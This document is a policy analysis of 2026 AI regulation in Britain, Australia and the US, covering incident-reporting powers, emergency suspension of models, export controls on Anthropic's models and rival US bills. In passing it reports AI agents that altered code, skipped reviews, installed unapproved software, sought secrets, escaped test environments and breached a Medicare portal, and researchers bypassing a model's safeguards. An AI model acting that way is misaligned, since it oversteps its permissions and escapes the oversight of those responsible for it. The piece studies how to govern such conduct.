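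The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models changed the debate. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the Bill covered only 12 infrastructure sectors. The government resisted the single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, but put forward 64 amendments. It tabled the AI amendment on 19 October. The amendment's purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

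Ministers could gather information about an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to Miller in *Cyber security*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes wider powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run tests themselves and impose sanctions on those that don't comply.

Further details will come in secondary legislation (the British term for delegated rules) after a consultation with industry. Parliament can usually accept or reject such rules but not amend them, so the consultation may be the best chance to change their wording. AI companies will probably be the best-informed participants.

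The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on a text before the Bill can become law.

### Too broad or too narrow

Smith objects that the clause would give ministers very wide discretion over companies anywhere in the world, and that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments. She also argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier".

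The AI clause has worldwide reach, as do other parts of the Bill. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill applies to data centres and other newly regulated businesses that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established. Without such a rule, the AI clause would miss most of the companies that matter, since the leading developers are American or Chinese.

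Her point about critical suppliers needs qualifying. In a factsheet written before the AI clause existed, the UK government says that regulators would designate critical suppliers, with the aim of covering the most important suppliers to essential and digital services. A developer would therefore not come under critical suppliers' duties merely because a power station used its chatbot.

Smith's argument about discretion is stronger. If secondary legislation will decide how far inspections go and what tests ministers can demand, Parliament is approving a power before it knows the limits. The debate on 24 November did little to clarify them. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

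In the same exchange, Miller, the chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, argues that the clause is too narrow. His company found its own AI agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. These actions were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task, and since none caused an incident, the clause would not apply. Miller also objects to the word "loss", because a company that never monitored its agents had no oversight to lose. A court might not read the phrase so literally, but ministers could remove the doubt by redrafting it.

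HelmGuard stands to gain if companies monitor their agents more closely, but Miller's examples are still relevant. He says that under the Bill a company would report a near miss like his voluntarily, if at all. The Bill would provide some early warning, because regulated organisations would have to report significant incidents that affect the security of their systems even when no disruption has followed. They would have to give a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. But an attack that a company's defences stop may not count as significant, and the duty falls on regulated services rather than on AI developers as such.

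Smith and Miller are mostly describing different parts of the clause, and both can be right. The clause would give ministers wide powers, but only after an incident had occurred. It wouldn't let AISI insist on testing a model before its release, and it covers cyber incidents but not help with making a biological weapon. It partly addresses the first and third of the four missing powers on the committee's list.

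Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to stop a model. In September, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had already proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems, with a right to challenge the decision in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs and ControlAI supported the proposal, but the government had not endorsed it. Under the text in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an emergency would require reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of a relevant network. The power would still be a response to damage under way,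 but it would let ministers intervene rather than investigate afterwards.

### What regulation has cost in delayed releases

Smith's main worry is that developers will respond to new powers by withholding their models from Britain, which has no general-purpose developer of its own. The best figures on this come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared release in the United States with release in the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

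Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% and 15%. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for model providers.

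Smith overstates the finding by citing the 7% as evidence that regulatory friction is "already delaying" British access. The figure covers eight years and includes delays with other causes, and GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld in Britain in the first five months of 2026. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build on it from the start.

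The study hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and companies may publicly blame regulators for a delay when the product was simply unfinished. Its percentages also give a minor release the same weight as a flagship. Most importantly for Britain, the study cannot show what burden a frontier AI law would impose, because Britain didn't have one.

Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is likely because the EU enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. A British regulator could therefore reduce delays by publishing clear guidance early, without giving up any powers. Some delays may also be worthwhile. If a regulator postpones a launch by three weeks and testers use the time to find a serious flaw, a study like GovAI's would count the delay but not the benefit of finding the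 flaw.

British access also depends on US government decisions. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. It suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Australia after the Medicare incident

Australia has its own AI Safety Institute, which has an agreement with AISI, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The Australian government had relied largely on existing law. Its *Keep Australians safe* lists reviews of how the law on copyright, healthcare and medical-device software applies to AI. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and said he would legislate national AI standards.

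In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The federal government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he considered its direct consequences minor.

Australian agencies carried out a rapid review and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. It published them on 10 November but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. Another is to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would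 commit if its model did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company had intended the harm.

No one has prosecuted OpenAI. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

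On the same day, the government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. It would enforce six duties with "significant penalties", while the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the duties and the main gaps. There is no draft law yet, so all the promises lack detail.

| What the government has promised | What it has not defined |
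|---|---|
| A regulator for "frontier AI" companies operating in Australia | Whether computing power, capability, revenue or something else brings a company under the law |
| Security controls throughout development and deployment | The standard the controls must meet |
| Duty to identify and manage serious risks | Which risks are "serious" |
| Independent evaluation of models | How much access evaluators get, and how the law protects trade secrets |
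| Rapid notification of incidents | What counts as an incident, and the deadline |
| Published safety and security frameworks | Whether the regulator can reject an inadequate framework |
| Duty to respond to updated standards and rules | Who writes the updates and how they become binding |
| Significant penalties | The amounts, and whether directors are personally liable |

None of the six duties gives the regulator the power to delay a release or suspend a service, a power the British committee considers essential, so a company willing to pay the penalty could go ahead anyway.

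The plan separates testing from enforcement, but the Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government is also trying to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give officials more "access and influence". A company deciding where to build a data centre would be well placed to ask for lighter obligations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and so has an interest in the answer, asked where qualified testers would come from.

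### Legislating after an incident

Albanese announced the national standards in July, two months before his government learned of the Medicare breach, so the breach did not start Australia's move towards legislation. But it probably influenced what the law will contain. A parliamentary committee on AI sent him early advice on 12 October, soon after the breach was disclosed, and each of the six duties matches one of the committee's recommendations.

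An incident can give a regulator a stronger mandate because companies can't dismiss the danger as speculation as easily once something has happened. Compulsory reporting is harder to argue against when the government has just spent about three months unaware that an AI agent had entered one of its systems. The breach also showed that Australia needed a power to require such reports, since even excellent arrangements for testing models would not have ensured that it heard from OpenAI.

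Legislators risk writing the mandate around the most recent failure. Britain's clause covers cyber incidents in which AI agents escape control, much like the events of the summer, but omits most of what worries the Commons committee. Australia's duty to manage "serious risks" could be much wider, but only if the definition includes dangers that have not yet caused political embarrassment, such as AI help with biological weapons.

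Timing may also favour the industry. Australian ministers made their promises while the breach was in the news, but they plan to introduce the law in 2027, after consultation. By then fewer people will be following the debate, while the affected companies will still have lawyers working on it. The definition of an incident also matters, because if it requires actual damage, a developer could lawfully keep quiet about an agent that entered a government system without harming it.

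The Australian committee also proposed stronger "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement action against it. The rapid review recommended exploring similar protections. They could encourage companies to report early, but if they are too generous, a company could report its own negligence to avoid a penalty. Legislators could limit that risk by protecting only the report itself, so that the regulator can still use evidence it finds independently.

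## The US executive: borrowed powers and voluntary agreements

Congress has never made a federal agency responsible for the safety of frontier AI, so presidents have used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. In October 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to require developers to report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. Seventeen months later, his Commerce Department used export controls to make an American company withdraw its newest models.

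### The order of 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump had just told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

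Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. That draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

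The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority. Officials later described the order as ruling out compulsory licensing, which goes further than the text. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used some of its existing authority.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

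Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including those it employed, could use either model anywhere in the world.

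Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Deliberate violations of export control law can lead to 20 years in prison, so defying the order was unrealistic.

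Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors', could do the same. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

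Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, handled such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department had to review the letter and that none did. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order, although their opinion wouldn't establish what a skilled foreign intelligence service could do with the model.

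The restriction ended through daily negotiations. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

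### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has regularly sent such letters about semiconductor shipments to China, but never one this broad.

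Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers accept that the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for that concern, but they know of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person regardless of country. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the Act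 required.

Both grounds depend on the less obvious claim that a company exports a model when a foreigner sends the model a prompt and gets an answer. The Bureau had taken the opposite view of software that customers use remotely in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had it.

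Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on enough of its answers, a method called distillation. The essay answers that the rules already exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good, but it assumes that distillation is about as slow and unreliable as reverse engineering, and no court has examined whether it is.

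Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce therefore never had to defend its reading of the law in court, and can use that reading again.

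### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". Sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Lutnick had also phoned Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

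OpenAI complied, but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company announced a general release for 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted."

That was true in law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But Altman had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. In those conditions, a request can be as effective as an order, and it would be harder to challenge in court because there may be no formal decision to contest.

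### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and does not regulate anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, and that the developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed.

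Unlike Britain's AISI, CAISI belongs to a department that has taken a model off the market, and Kessler's testimony suggests that CAISI's assessments can inform such decisions. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI an unprotected model may therefore also be giving evidence to the department's regulators.

CAISI also relies on companies to build some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions created with the data company Scale AI, which tested about 30 models on them. Scale keeps the questions unpublished so that developers can't train their models to answer them. But Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, so the test's secrecy depends on Scale's internal barriers.

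In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. It then joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that escape control during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. All ten are voluntary, so a company breaks no federal rule by ignoring them, even if it tells nobody about an escape.

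### The FTC and the White House Accord

Unlike CAISI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC's main power over such companies comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

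Deception is easier for the FTC to prove than unfairness. If a developer advertised secure testing while knowing that its agents kept escaping, the FTC could argue that the developer had misled its customers. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A chatbot that leaks medical records fits that test much better than a model that might one day help someone make a weapon.

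Section 5 is also a slow tool. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, so it seeks a settlement or an order and can then fine the company for breaching it. Such orders often last 20 years, and the FTC could use them to impose safety requirements on one developer at a time.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement has four steps, by NDTV Profit's count, and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no official can fine a company for ignoring it or stop one from leaving. A company that falsely tells customers it follows the Accord could still be deceiving them under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but the FTC would have to be willing to bring a case over an agreement the president negotiated.

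### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. A president can create such a body without Congress. Its members can coordinate agencies, gather information from them, negotiate with companies and urge Commerce or the FTC to act. They cannot fine a developer, demand its records or block a release on their own authority, because a president cannot give a new office powers over companies that Congress has not granted. The Force's influence depends on Clayton's access to the president and on the agencies that have such powers.

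By November, officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press investigation carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which appears to summarise the same investigation, adds that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its regular assessments. An informal reporting line changes nobody's legal powers, but it could let people who negotiate with developers see test results early and ask for changes, and outsiders would have no way to know.

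Congress may soon learn more about AI companies and their ties to the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate both subjects.

### What the courts might allow

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still consider the agency's expertise. An agency that extends an old law to cover AI must therefore show that its reading is the best one. Commerce would also have to explain why its own bureau had read the export rules differently since 2009.

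*Loper Bright* is a smaller obstacle to export controls than to FTC orders, which companies can challenge in the ordinary way. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency and the statute on which *Loper Bright* rests. A developer challenging an export control would probably have to argue that Commerce had clearly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, and judges rarely accept the first argument.

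The major questions doctrine is a separate limit, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance (*West Virginia v. EPA*, 2022). A general licensing system for frontier models, built on export law, would be an obvious target for a challenge, more so than an 18-day restriction on two models. The doctrine may therefore encourage officials to act by private letter against one company at a time, which makes regulation less predictable. It is uncertain how far the doctrine applies in national security cases. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

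*Trump v. Slaughter* began when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom the law protected from removal without cause. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the ruling lets presidents remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The decision leaves the meaning of Section 5 unchanged but lets a president decide how aggressively the FTC enforces its reading of it, and against whom. The FTC may adopt a broad reading under one president and drop it under the next. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another, and prefers an industry body supervised by the government. The Treasury has backed a similar plan.

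### Speed, bargaining and conflicts of interest

Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. If the Amazon researchers had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, even three days might have been too slow. The government can reasonably issue an emergency order before all the evidence is in if a hearing and published reasons follow, but in this case they did not. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

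Without published reasons, other developers couldn't learn which flaws would get a model withdrawn. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The order also did little about the behaviour in Amazon's report if, as Anthropic found, models still on the market could reproduce it.

The government was also in dispute with Anthropic as a customer. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Just Security notes that this made some people suspect the June order singled Anthropic out. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence against that, but suspicion is hard to dispel when the government acts by private letter. A developer may also concede more in a contract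 dispute if it knows that another department can take its product offline.

Commerce both promotes and restricts American technology. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A month later, Commerce barred every foreign national from Fable, citing Chinese military intelligence among its concerns. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but have not announced any findings.

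The settlement with Anthropic created a further conflict. When Anthropic announced the end of the restriction, it promised staff to work alongside government evaluators, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and test methods that officials could use across the industry. CAISSI's budget is only about $10 million a year, according to Head Topics, so it needs the help. But it would depend on a company it is supposed to assess independently. A smaller developer that received the same letter would also have much less to offer.

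## The US Congress: rival bills for a federal AI regulator

Congress could replace these borrowed powers with a statute, and by autumn 2026 it had several drafts to choose from. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic wrote a rival bill and showed it privately to lawmakers a few months after Commerce had forced its newest models offline. Under either bill, Commerce could get a dangerous model stopped, but the commerce secretary would make the decision under the FRONTIER Act and a judge would make it under Anthropic's draft.

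The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published for comment on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split up the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to handle it as a single bill. The June draft applied to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and would have overridden some state laws for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The FRONTIER Act has different thresholds and no time limit on preemption.

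### Who is covered and what they must report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents |
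| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; send Commerce regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A developer that spent $15 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

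The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below its threshold.

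Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they had good reason to believe one had happened. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that most of these triggers require no actual harm, and interprets an escape from a test environment as a reportable loss of control. That interpretation is probably right, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company that caught an escaped agent within an hour might argue that it had never lost control.

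The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a safety incident. But it has no channel for reporting other violations and doesn't protect employees from dismissal. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstates this gap by saying that whistleblowers have no way to report violations.

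### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A company that promised little could pass easily, although Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough.

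Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard favours optimistic estimates. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $50 billion in benefits and there is a 10% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. The bill doesn't explain how to estimate either figure, and the developer will usually know most about the benefits.

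The verifier must report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response. No clause directly penalises a developer for rejecting the verifier's advice, though Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action is required.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it uses the expertise of private specialists while leaving licensing to Commerce. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods. But verifiers would also compete for customers, because each developer would choose its own. Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models, but the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

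*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, lists the Under Secretary's office's jobs, which include licensing, writing the detailed rules and reviewing developers' incident reports. Yet the bill gives the office no money beyond fees to run the register of developers. The June draft included $300 million over three years for CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

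### The secretary's emergency order

Under section 8 the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

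- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that public sources don't;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This definition is loose because it covers a present risk of later harm. A model that could help someone make a pathogen next year arguably presents a risk today. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so lawyers could dispute whether a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths is "material".

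The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order takes effect, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can request a hearing during the first ten days. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

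Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order followed. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. The 18-day restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 was short enough to have run entirely under a provisional order. But the secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, disclose the evidence at any hearing, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

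Breaking an emergency order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting, audit and verification duties is usually $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports could also sue over these breaches.

Section 8 would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June export order, because Commerce could have said it acted to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, arguably a different ground.

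### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico disclosed Anthropic's draft on 16 October. A spokesperson said it reflected the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These thresholds would include a laboratory that spends enough on research even if it has no sales. Published accounts give the thresholds for the framework, not for the bill itself.

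Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to Commerce. Evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer periodically. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

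Neither Commerce nor any other agency could then order the model's suspension. Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to do so. The draft has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) but lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Help with a chemical or nuclear weapon would apparently not qualify.

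Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other frontier developers had gone, CNA reports. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### One incident under both bills

Suppose a company has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI over three years, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. On day 0 its engineers discover that an agent has left a test environment and entered a payment company's network. The damage so far is $40 million, with no injuries. The company's outside evaluator is conducting a review that ends on day 30. On day 5 the evaluator concludes that copies of the model could soon do the same to several banks at once, causing $3 billion in damage.

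| Step | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports the escape | By day 3 | Compulsory, but published accounts give no deadline |
| Evaluator must warn Commerce | By day 8 | By day 33 |
| Who can suspend the model | The secretary, as soon as he makes a preliminary determination | A judge, once Commerce has applied and made its case |
| Ordinary court review | Only after a final order, perhaps as late as day 48 | Before the suspension starts |

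The last date assumes that the secretary serves a provisional order on day 3, when the company's report arrives. The company has until day 13 to ask for a hearing, the secretary has 30 days to rule, and the provisional order expires on day 48 unless a final order replaces it first.

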